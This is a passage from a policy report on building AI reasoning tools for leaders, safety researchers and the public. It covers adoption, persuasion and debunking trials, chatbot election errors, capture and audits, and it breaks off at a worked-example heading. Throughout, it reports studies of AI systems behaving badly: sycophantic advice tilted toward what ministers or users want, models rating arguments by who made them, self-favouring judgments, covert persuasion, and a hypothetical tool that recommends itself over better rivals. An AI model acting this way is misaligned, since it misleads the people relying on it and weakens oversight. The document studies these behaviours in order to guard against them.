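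One result is weak evidence, but a company that releases a model every month or two would have six to twelve results after a year. That record would address the mistrust that has held forecasting back. It would also make the threat to status worse, because the head of product might forecast less accurately than the tool ten times in a row. Keeping individual scores private at first, and showing leaders only the tool's scores, might make the arrangement easier to accept.

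The tool would also have to be ready before an urgent decision comes up. Staff with 30 minutes to judge an alert will not learn new software, but they might use a checklist that the tool helped them write a month earlier.

### Tools for safety researchers

Safety researchers are the easiest of the three groups to reach. Many can install a tool the same day they hear about it, without approval from a minister or a security office. They also make decisions with deadlines, such as which project to start next quarter or whether a result is ready to publish. The main question is whether current models are good enough at safety research to help.

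A research group can test a tool by taking ten finished projects, giving the tool the original question and data for each, and having someone grade the tool's work and the original without knowing which is which. The projects should be unpublished, because the model's training data may otherwise have included the answers. The grader should be a person, since language models can give their own writing higher grades.

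General benchmarks are a poor substitute for this because, as Magesh and colleagues note, such benchmarks often miss the details of a workplace that determine whether a system succeeds there.

A tool can be useful even if its work falls well below an employee's standard, as long as correcting the work takes less time than doing it from scratch. On the harder claims in Colorado, correcting the tool's work took up all the time it had saved.

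Until a group has run such a test, it is safer to use the tool for finding gaps in a draft, checking citations or repeating a known analysis than for choosing what to study. A researcher can usually spot a mistake in the first three tasks within minutes, but a badly chosen project can waste a year.

The builder preparing for March could start with safety researchers. A dozen of them could try the tool and give detailed criticism within a week, while the ministry's security review is still under way.

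## Reaching the public and improving what it believes

The builder of a public tool has to get millions of people to use it in their spare time and on their own initiative, but doesn't have to pass a security review or win over an adviser.

### Four routes to a mass audience

A standalone app or website gives the builder the most control. According to the University of Chicago, CivicChats lets people discuss their state's ballot measures with a chatbot. It has one mode that explains a measure evenhandedly, another that argues against the user's position, and a third that asks what it would take to change the user's mind. But people have to hear about an app like this, decide to try it, and remember it at the next election.

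A browser add-on marks up pages that people are already reading, so they don't have to remember to ask for a check. But they have to install it, and it usually doesn't work in phone apps. Somebody also has to pay for checking everything each user reads.

Users don't have to install a feature that is built into a social platform. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, which adds corrections and context beneath misleading posts. But the platform's owner has to agree to the feature and can remove it.

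The way to reach the most people is through the default behaviour of AI assistants, which more than a billion people already use. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that about half of American adults use chatbots and that 60% read the AI summaries in Google's search results. If AI companies improve how these products answer political questions, users get the improvement without doing anything.

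### Where a separate product loses people

The table uses mostly invented numbers to follow a million American adults through each step from hearing about a tool to keeping a corrected belief.

| Step | Separate app | Assistant's default |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tried | 20,000 | 490,000 |
| Used on a political question | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| False belief corrected | 500 | 4,000 |
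| Correction kept | 250 | 2,000 |

The 490,000 figure is based on the share of adults who use chatbots. The 80,000 figure is based on *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms. The table's numbers for the app are based on the assumption that 2% of people try it and half of those ask it a political question, since the app is meant for such questions.

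Both columns assume that 5% of people who ask a political question drop a false belief as a result, and that half of these corrections last. The 5% figure would hold if a quarter of the people asking held a relevant false belief and a fifth of those changed their minds.

98% of people never get as far as asking the app a question. About five in six of the assistant's users never ask it about the election, but it still corrects eight times as many people as the app does. To match that, the app would have to correct 40% of the people who ask it a political question, instead of 5%.

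An add-on would probably do no better than the app, since installing one takes more effort than visiting a website. But people see a platform feature or a search summary even when they have no political question in mind.

Estimates of how many people ask assistants about politics depend on the survey's wording. In May, 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information, according to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). Labow reports that in September's AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. Pew's figure of 8% is much lower, probably in part because Pew asked what people were doing, while the other surveys counted plans. If the share were 21% instead of 8%, the assistant's advantage over the app would be 21 to one.

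The app may still be worth building. A company would hesitate to make its assistant argue against every user's position, but a small website can try that on volunteers. If it works, the company may copy it.

### Chatbots against ordinary search

A new tool has to improve on what people would have done without it, which is often to search the web. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with search in a randomised trial of 1,147 UK residents (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). Some participants used a chatbot (Claude 3.5, GPT-4o or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), and the other two served as a comparison. Before and after the research, participants rated their agreement with 16 statements, half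 of them true and half false, on a seven-point scale.

Research made people agree more with true statements and less with false ones, about equally in both groups. The changes were small, less than a fifth of a point. The result was similar for all three chatbots. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, two minutes sooner than the others.

The trial doesn't quite show that chatbots and search teach people equally well. On the study's statistical scale, researching a topic had an effect of 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, but it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.13, and the top of that range is half the effect of doing the research. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 as negligible, so the trial doesn't rule out a difference that matters. The chatbots tested are also old by now, and search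 engines have since added AI summaries.

Still, the result suggests that the table overstates the benefit of both routes, because many of the people counted in it would have learned the same thing anyway. Suppose an ordinary assistant already corrects 4% of those who ask a political question, and an improved one would correct 5%. The improvement adds 800 corrections per million adults, of which 400 last. If the app also corrects 5% of its users, and they would otherwise have asked the ordinary assistant, it adds 100 corrections, of which 50 last. Improving the assistant still adds eight times as many corrections as the app, but each gain is a fifth of the one shown in the table.

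Using chatbots may also make people worse at judging claims. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a trial in India, Singapore and the United States, found signs that chatbot users became less able to tell true claims from false ones between its two waves. The combined estimate was borderline statistically significant and the waves used different test questions, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

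### Changing the minds of committed believers

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because many psychologists had thought that evidence alone could not change committed believers' minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that after a short conversation with a chatbot, people's confidence in a conspiracy theory they believed fell by about a fifth on average, and that the drop lasted at least two months.

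The method still works with newer models, and the reason it works is now clearer. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A model then answered those reasons with evidence.

In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by only 1.4 points in a comparison group that talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Most of those who started above 50 became less sure but stayed above it, while 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the comparison group.

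The first experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments cut the drop from 10.9 points to 3.8. None of the other changes made a detectable difference, including warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, and roughly halving the length of the replies. These comparisons could easily have missed a difference of less than about six points.

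A single message also had an estimated 79% of the effect of a conversation. This seems encouraging for notes and search summaries, which are single messages too. However, the message in the experiment responded to the reasons the participant had just typed in, while a note has to be the same for everyone.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested conversations with an AI within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Talking to the AI lowered belief in participants' own theories by about seven points more than talking about an unrelated topic. Other participants read a fixed list of the known facts, and the figures imply that this lowered belief by only about one point. The list may have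 been weaker because few facts were available so soon, but an assistant that can ask for the user's reasons still seems to have a real advantage over a fixed notice.

The evidence is mixed on whether these conversations make people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories. Two months after the Trump experiment, police caught another would-be assassin. The odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the incident were about half as high among people who had taken part in the debunking conversation. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no significant effect on belief in conspiracy theories about a church shooting in Michigan, though participants scored about three points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

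Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a conversation that challenged their beliefs. The conversations also worked on people with little trust in AI, lowering their belief by about 11 points in data pooled from three experiments. Outside a study, though, such people may never open a chatbot, let alone ask it to test a belief they value. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) showed that the same method can also increase belief in conspiracies.

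### Notes on social media posts

Any contributor to Community Notes can propose a note, but X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to take over the system. It also means a correct note may never appear if one side dislikes it.

Most research on Community Notes measures how far posts spread, and it suggests that notes work but come late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues, in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), studied about 40,000 posts and estimated that a note reduced reposts after it appeared by about 46%, but reduced total reposts over a post's life by less than 12%. These figures imply that only about a quarter of the reposts were still to come when the note appeared. If half were still to come, the same effect would cut the total by about 23%. Yuwei Chuai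 and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that introducing Community Notes had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and thought the notes were probably too slow.

AI could shorten the delay before Community Notes appear on X. Bots already write some notes, although people still have to approve them. Forethought suggests also using a model to predict whether readers across the political spectrum will find a note helpful. The platform could show promising notes at once and check the predictions against real ratings later, though some bad notes would appear before anyone had rated them.

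There is less evidence about whether notes change what readers believe. In an experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted notes more than plain warning labels and got better at spotting misleading posts. Human contributors wrote those notes, and there is little good evidence on how AI-written notes affect beliefs.

Notes are suited to claims that people can check. For example, a note could correct a post that misstates what the superintelligence bill would ban, but it could hardly settle whether the ban is a good idea.

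### Knowing more, changing a view and acting

A funder who wants the public to push for safer AI needs more than corrected facts. Suppose a voter asks an assistant about a proposed law requiring outside safety tests and learns what the tests measure. She may then decide to support the law, and may write to her senator. A tool can inform people without changing what they support or do, and most experiments measure only what people learn.

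Some evidence suggests that learning changes people's views on policy. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who researched a topic moved towards progressive positions on it, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. The trial can't show whether they moved because the facts favoured those positions or because the sources leaned that way.

The evidence that these tools change behavior is weaker. For Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, researchers built a voter guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used it said they were more likely to vote, which is weaker evidence than actual turnout, and their policy preferences more closely matched their chosen candidates' positions. In the Kirk experiment, conversations reduced belief in conspiracy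 theories but did not affect support for political violence, perhaps because hardly any participants supported it to begin with.

Very few experiments look at what people learn about AI risk, and evidence is lacking on whether an AI tool can improve their understanding of it. The closest large study is probably *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about AI as a threat to humanity made people more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. So headlines can change how worried people are, but most Americans are already worried and lack an understanding of which policies would help.

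The conspiracy experiments are an uncertain guide here. Researchers could be confident that most of the theories were false, so they knew which way beliefs should move. Nobody can check a voter's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way. If a chatbot moves that estimate from 5% to 20%, the voter may have learned something or may just have been swayed by a fluent argument. The chatbot's maker also has a stake in what voters believe about this risk.

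A trial could avoid some of this by focusing on the policies. It could quiz people on what a bill requires, ask whether they support it, and offer them a button that sends a message to their representative. Repeating the quiz a month later would show how much they remembered.

### How often assistants get elections wrong

The route that reaches the most people spreads errors as efficiently as corrections. In June, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 typical voter questions for each of ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They judged 29% of the English answers incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. The 12% that were inaccurate or outdated were the most likely to mislead a voter. Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day in two answers.

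The researchers chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national error rate may be lower. In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English.

Voters may also see different answers from the ones in the test, because de la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models through developer interfaces. These give programmers direct access to a model and may lack the instructions and filters that a company adds to its consumer app.

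Error rates also depend on the questions and on what counts as an error. A Forum AI study found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

By a rough calculation, such errors could affect nearly 4 million people, or about 1.4% of adults. In the AP-NORC poll, 12% of adults had used AI to find out how to vote or planned to. The estimate assumes that all of them did so and that 12% of them got an inaccurate or outdated answer. The true number is probably lower, because some never carried out the plan and others checked an official website. But States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that leading AI platforms did not consistently direct voters to their state's election site.

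Questions about voting rules should be easy for an assistant, since an official page has the answers. Questions about AI policy have no such page, so a good score on voting rules would be weak evidence of how well an assistant explains the superintelligence bill.

### Persuading the people who set the default

Some assistants do much better than others. In the June test, 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers asked each question only once, so the exact gap is uncertain, but the difference suggests that some companies could greatly improve their assistants' answers.

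A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, control most of this route. A funder who wants to reach the public may therefore end up trying to persuade a few dozen product leaders. Most of them don't decide whether to train or release a model, but many of the lessons about champions and timing still apply.

One way to influence AI developers is to test their products and publish the results. Forethought proposes tests of whether an assistant is honest, well calibrated and willing to disagree with its user. In a "flip test", the tester describes the same scenario twice and changes only which company is involved. If the assistant judges its own maker more gently than a rival, it is biased. A similar test changes the opinion the user hints at, to see whether the assistant just agrees. Forethought expects most people will never look up the scores, so it would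 write them for journalists. Developers could also use the tests in training.

Product leaders will worry that corrections may annoy users and drive them to a more agreeable chatbot. The conspiracy experiments are somewhat reassuring, because short, factual replies worked about as well as long ones and the AI didn't have to hide its purpose. But the experiments didn't test whether users would leave, since participants couldn't switch to another chatbot halfway through.

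Companies also have to put such features where people will come across them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* previews a public tool for checking whether an image came from the company's own systems. The tool helps people who already doubt an image and know where to check it. A warning inside the social media app where people see the image would reach many more, but OpenAI would need the app's owner to cooperate.

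An outside builder can make the decision easier by providing evidence. The Stanford voter guide, for example, grounded its answers in a vetted source and measured the effect in a randomised trial. A company could then test the same change on 1% of its users. For a company with 100 million users, that is a million people, enough to detect a small improvement in accuracy and to find out whether corrections drive users away.

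## Preventing capture, manipulation and unequal advantage

An AI reasoning tool is captured when it puts the interests of its maker or sponsor, or the wishes of its user, ahead of accuracy. A captured tool that people trust can do more harm than a tool they ignore. Capture takes different forms with each audience. A minister's briefing tool may play down bad news, while a public voter guide may be subtly slanted towards its owner's views.

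### Advice that bends towards the user

Flattery can get into a briefing without anyone intending it. Suppose an aide asks an AI tool what the evidence on a policy supports and, as some government guidance recommends, mentions which minister the answer is for. The model leans towards a reading of the evidence that this minister would welcome. The aide checks the facts, finds nothing false and passes the answer on, so the minister reads that the evidence supports their existing view.

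AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how algorithms affect society, ran small tests of this kind. In one, described in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), a chatbot drafted replies about AI regulation to the offices of two German politicians. Both offices wanted to be "evidence-based" and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The reply to Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU favoured caution about sweeping regulation. Both replies expressed medium confidence.

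The test can't show that the name alone reversed the answer, because each email also mentioned that office's own worries about regulation, and the prompt told the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Marsh did not try to estimate how often such reversals happen, and in some other tests a similar change made no difference.

Another test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The chatbot rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economics institute at ETH Zurich, but at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. Many people would do the opposite and take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded a usual opponent.

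*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes the original audit of such ratings, which had only 26 runs on two models. In eight of those runs, the ratings did not change. Most runs tested every source within one conversation, so earlier answers may have affected later ones. Loi then ran a larger study that made each request separately and collected 2,976 ratings, mostly from newer models. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average rating of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, so it varies by model as well as by argument.

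A builder can reduce flattery by splitting a tool's work into two steps. The tool first assesses the evidence without knowing who is asking or what they hope to hear, then adapts the length and format for the minister who asked. This can withhold useful context from the first step, since a finance minister and a health minister may need different evidence about the same policy. The builder can restore that context by giving the first step a plain question about budgets, for example, without the minister's name or opinion.

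### Why a sceptical user still learns less

A minister who knows that the tool flatters can't fully correct for it by discounting its good news. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser that has information the user lacks, and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The adviser therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. A sophisticated user can remove the predictable part of the tilt, but the adviser's messages also respond less to the facts, so they leave out information that the user can't recover.

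In a simple example with invented numbers, a new AI model has a risk score of either 40 or 80. The minister thinks the two are equally likely but hopes for 40. Every report contains a random error of up to 10 points either way.

| Adviser | Reports if the true score is 40 | Reports if the true score is 80 | What a sophisticated minister can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 30–50 | 70–90 | Always which score is true |
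| Takes 20 off every score | 10–30 | 50–70 | Always which score is true, after adding 20 back |
| Softens only bad news, turning 80 into 50 | 30–50 | 40–60 | Which score is true, but only half the time |

With the last adviser, a report of 45 is equally likely whether the true score is 40 or 80. Half of all reports fall in this overlap, between 40 and 50, and leave the minister as uncertain as before. A naive minister does worse, believing the score is about 50 if it is actually 80.

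Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed users get less distorted advice, which is a reason for a ministry to keep its own experts. The distortion matters most when a user's hopes and expectations differ, as with a minister who hopes a model is safe but suspects it isn't. This minister might have acted on a clear warning, so the distortion makes unforced errors harder to prevent.

Checking more answers doesn't necessarily stop an AI company from distorting them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) considers a user who doesn't know how reliable a model is in her field and a company that wants it to look as reliable as advertised. If she checks surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company gains by keeping some answers close to what she already believes. If she checks all answers at the same rate, the company gains by exaggerating,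 presumably because a bold answer makes the model look well informed. No pattern of checking makes honesty the company's best policy. Published accuracy scores for her field would help, because the company's advantage depends on her not knowing how reliable the model is.

The best experimental evidence is more reassuring than these models. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together if they had chatted than if they hadn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chats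 would move participants further apart.

A more flattering version of the chatbot brought people together less, though it didn't push them apart. This fits the minister's case, because flattering advice can be better than none and still worse than honest advice. But the participants were choosing between options in a study and had no career or party to protect, so a minister might respond differently.

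It is less clear whether companies profit from flattery. In one study, participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a flattering model more after discussing a real conflict in their lives. People may want comfort when they discuss a quarrel but accuracy when they discuss an investment. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* recounts that when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o agree with almost anything, users complained and the company withdrew it. Users may not notice a milder change.

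### Suppliers, shared mistakes and plans for power

Governments increasingly get their AI tools from companies they may have to regulate. Marsh reports that Britain's Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini and that its Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants.

Suppose a regulator uses one company's assistant for all its drafting. Over two years, the regulator moves its templates and records into that company's system, and staff forget how they worked before. Then the regulator has to decide whether to fine the company. The assistant drafts the options and describes a fine as legally risky. That may be true, or the model may be biased towards its maker, and the regulator has nothing to compare the advice with. The regulator would also struggle to stop using the assistant if the company raised its prices.

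The regulator can regularly use a second supplier and send it every question about the first. It can also run a model that anyone can download, as Switzerland's GovGPT does with Meta's Llama. Either option requires another security review, and the downloadable model may be weaker.

A second supplier gives less protection against shared mistakes. Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, APARC, describes an experiment in which Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki asked five models from three companies which party to support in a Japanese election. All five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* suggests that this happens because news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI systems, while some campaign websites stay open and the models treat their content as neutral data.

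Suppose three tools are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on one question in 1,000. If every error comes from the same missing newspaper articles, all three are wrong together on one question in ten, and their agreement doesn't make an answer more likely to be correct. Offices can address this by varying the evidence as well as the model, for instance by paying for news archives and having one person read the original documents. Doing so uses some of the time and money they bought the tool to save.

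Accurate tools can be dangerous when people use them for malicious ends. A president who wants to postpone an election could ask a scenario tool how the courts, the army and broadcasters would react, and might learn from hundreds of simulations which order of moves meets the least resistance. 80,000 Hours expects the tools to prevent more harm than they enable, because it guesses that people with truly malicious aims are uncommon. But it names a power grab as one of the most extreme risks.

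A builder could make the tool refuse such requests or report them to an independent inspector. But refusals would also obstruct constitutional lawyers preparing to defend the election, and a president who controls the tool could remove the refusals. Letting the legislature, the courts and the opposition run the same simulations is safer. An informed public would help too, since many power grabs need popular support.

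### Persuasion presented as neutral help

A public tool can start out neutral and become persuasive because of how its owner measures success. Suppose the owner of a voter guide counts how many users change their minds, and trains the guide to give more of the replies that changed them. The guide gets better at changing minds whether or not its claims are true, but it still looks like a source of facts to users.

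The largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive suggests that accuracy would suffer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers used AI, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

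A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In the first experiment, more than a third of the effect remained after a month. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, and training with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points. Other changes had larger effects, but accuracy also fell.

| Change | Extra persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
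|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | Fell from 78% to 62% in one version of GPT-4o |
| Moving from the August 2024 to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o | 3.5 points | Fell by 12.5 points |
| Having open models generate at least 12 replies and send the one most likely to persuade | 2.3 points | Fell by 2.2 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points and produced about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the shift, because one model that was told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Pushing a model to produce many facts apparently makes it less accurate, and a builder may be able to remove the errors while keeping much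 of the persuasive effect.

Later studies confirm that chatbots can persuade, but their findings differ on how. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign adverts did. It also found that calls to action were associated with larger changes of opinion, while explicit sources and numbers were not. Hackenburg's follow-up, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), found that in experiments using petitions, conversations also changed political behaviour.

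All these studies put people into a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built an assistant that 3,160 people used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This moved support by about one percentage point, which could be chance, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. On a more sensitive scale, the hidden persuasion had a small but detectable effect.

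It failed mainly for lack of opportunity, since the topic never came up for four in ten users in that group and the rest usually got only a passing remark. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that tried this with a general assistant would gain little and might lose customers.

A dedicated reasoning tool, such as a voter guide, is different because people open it to discuss politics. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave half of them a favourable slant. Opinions moved about five times as far as under eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. So the weak result for hidden persuasion shouldn't reassure anyone building a tool specifically for political questions.

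The owner can judge the guide by whether users answer factual questions more accurately after using it, and ignore whether they changed their position. Outsiders can also detect a slant, because it has to appear in the guide's answers. They can ask it the same questions every week and look for changes. They would have to repeat this check after each update.

### Control over what counts as true

A tool that labels claims true or false is valuable to anyone in power. A government can push a company to adjust its model by defining "bias", threatening penalties or withholding contracts. Every user then gets the adjusted answers, usually without knowing anything changed. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* doubts that AI will change public opinion much overall, but it treats state control over AI development as one of the more serious dangers, because governments can build their preferred version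 of events into the technology.

The US Federal Trade Commission issued a statement in 2026 about chatbots and ideological bias. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, found that the statement's only example of a company that might be tempted to slant answers was Anthropic, and that its source was a Fox News story about one employee's 2023 paper. A regulator may have good reasons to act against deceptive chatbots, but that story is thin evidence for singling out a company already in conflict with the administration.

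Owners can interfere too. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. People noticed at once because the claims were so out of place.

Cheaper persuasion could also give elites a reason to keep a country divided. In the model in *Polarization by Design* (2025), a ruling elite needs majority support for its policies. The policy it wants may change with circumstances, so it benefits from an evenly split public, which is easier to tip either way. When persuasion is expensive, the elite mostly leaves opinion alone. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite intervenes more often and pushes the public towards an even split. This result is theoretical, and the Velez experiment suggests that persuasion through ordinary chatbots is still harder than in the model's cheapest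 cases.

In an essay for Forethought, Finnveden suggests that several institutions with different political loyalties check the same AI system. If a conservative and a progressive institute both find that a tool labels claims fairly, each side has a reason to trust the tool. This takes longer than appointing one authority, and on some questions the institutions will never agree. On those, the tool can show both positions instead of a verdict. Finnveden is wary of laws against false statements by AI, which could help if courts applied them only to blatant cases but could also become a political weapon.

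Commercial pressure is easier to overlook. The owner of a free tool may sell advertising to fund it. If an industry facing a ballot measure becomes a large customer, staff may learn which answers upset it. Tech Policy Press lists advertiser influence among the risks of asking chatbots how to vote. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to ask them before the October 2025 election. Finnveden would consider a law against paying a company to make its AI more favourable to the payer. A builder can go further and refuse money from anyone the tool might have to assess. That rules out AI companies, political parties and many of the richest sponsors, so the tool will probably be smaller.

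### Undetected errors and misplaced trust

Forethought's two biggest worries about these tools apply even when nobody intends harm. One is that powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. Developers can improve a forecasting tool by comparing its forecasts with events. They have no such test for a tool that clarifies whether a digital mind deserves moral consideration, so they may train it to give answers people find helpful. But people can find wrong arguments satisfying. More training then makes the tool's answers more satisfying even when they are wrong, and the users who might have spotted the problem increasingly rely on the tool to judge arguments.

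Forethought admits that it has no clear solution. A partial solution is to use such a tool only to produce arguments and let people who disagree with one another draw the conclusion, but this loses much of the speed that made the tool attractive.

The other worry is trust lock-in, where wide use and trust reinforce each other until people can't easily abandon a tool that doesn't deserve either. Suppose a mediocre fact-checker is the first to become popular. Newspapers link to its verdicts, and schools teach pupils to look for its badge. A year later a rival appears that makes half as many mistakes. People may stay with the worse tool because they ask it whether the rival is any good, and it recommends itself instead.

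Forethought argues against delaying launch until a tool is excellent, because some tool will get the early advantage anyway, and if careful builders hold back, a careless one may get it. This is a good argument against leaving the market to others, but it doesn't justify launching a tool that is hard to leave. A careful builder can launch early and still publish its errors, let users take their data elsewhere and show rivals' verdicts beside its own. Some users will leave as a result, and investors may object.

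### Restricted or open access

A funder worried about misuse may want to give a tool only to vetted offices. Vetting can keep out obvious criminals, and the funder can withdraw access, but the people who pass are mostly those who already have power. If a governing party can forecast which promises voters will punish and the opposition can't, the tool helps the government stay in office whether or not it governs well. Forethought worries that whoever has the best tools will turn better information into money or political success, and use that to stay ahead.

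Open access also lets fraudsters and would-be autocrats use the tool. How much harm a restriction would prevent depends on what else they could use. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by adding a system that picked the most persuasive reply. Withholding a voter guide from a propagandist therefore achieves little, but restrictions could achieve much more for tools that draw on private government records or plan moves against named opponents.

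Even with open access, people can't all use the tools equally. If a scenario exercise costs $200, as in the earlier example, a company with a $2 million budget can run 10,000, while an opposition party with $2,000 can run ten. AI companies also have models they haven't released. A funder who wants rivals to check each other has to publish the software and also pay for some of the opposition's computing and training.

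Finnveden argues that if the tools become powerful enough, it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time. Most tools for forecasting, fact-checking and analysing public sources should probably be public, with subsidies for those who can't afford to use them well. Restricting access makes more sense for features that mainly help someone defeat or deceive a particular target, though those features should still go to more than one side or to none.

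### Six checks

Officials' use of AI is hard to inspect. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Marsh reports that Britain released seven of its technology secretary's ChatGPT questions to *New Scientist*, then rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

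Publishing every prompt would probably lead officials to use AI tools on their private phones instead. A ministry could publish which tools it uses for which decisions, and let an independent auditor read a sample of the prompts in confidence. The auditor would need clear instructions. Marsh complains that official guidance often requires human oversight without explaining how a reviewer should detect an answer that is accurate but slanted.

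A small funder can't pay for every check below. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate tools instead of building them. An audit is a sensible place to start because it can cover several tools at once and serve both leaders and the public.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Answers that change with the user's party or the company under discussion | A slant that nobody thought to test for | New tests after every update |
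| Published track records | Overconfidence and frequent errors | Bad answers to questions that events won't settle for years | Months of scoring, and public embarrassment |
| Several suppliers | Dependence on one company, and errors peculiar to its model | Errors from sources that all the models share | A second security review and more training |
| Disclosure of official use | Many offices relying on the same tool | Use on private phones | Record-keeping, and less candid questions |
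| Simultaneous access for rivals and opposition parties | One side's head start | Differences in money, staff and skill | Subsidies, and a launch that waits for the slowest group |
| Funding free of conflicts | Pressure to favour a sponsor | The builders' own political biases | A smaller budget |

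## Comparing the options with numbers and testing the choice

A funder can compare the two audiences by estimating how much each option would lower the probability of a catastrophe. For leaders, the estimate multiplies three terms:

*Risk reduction = chance that leaders use the tool on the decision × chance that it changes their choice for the better × fall in the probability of catastrophe from the better choice.*

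The public doesn't make the decision, so for a tool aimed at the public, the first two terms become the shift in public opinion and the effect of that shift on the chance of a safer law. The last term is the fall in risk from that law.

### A worked example

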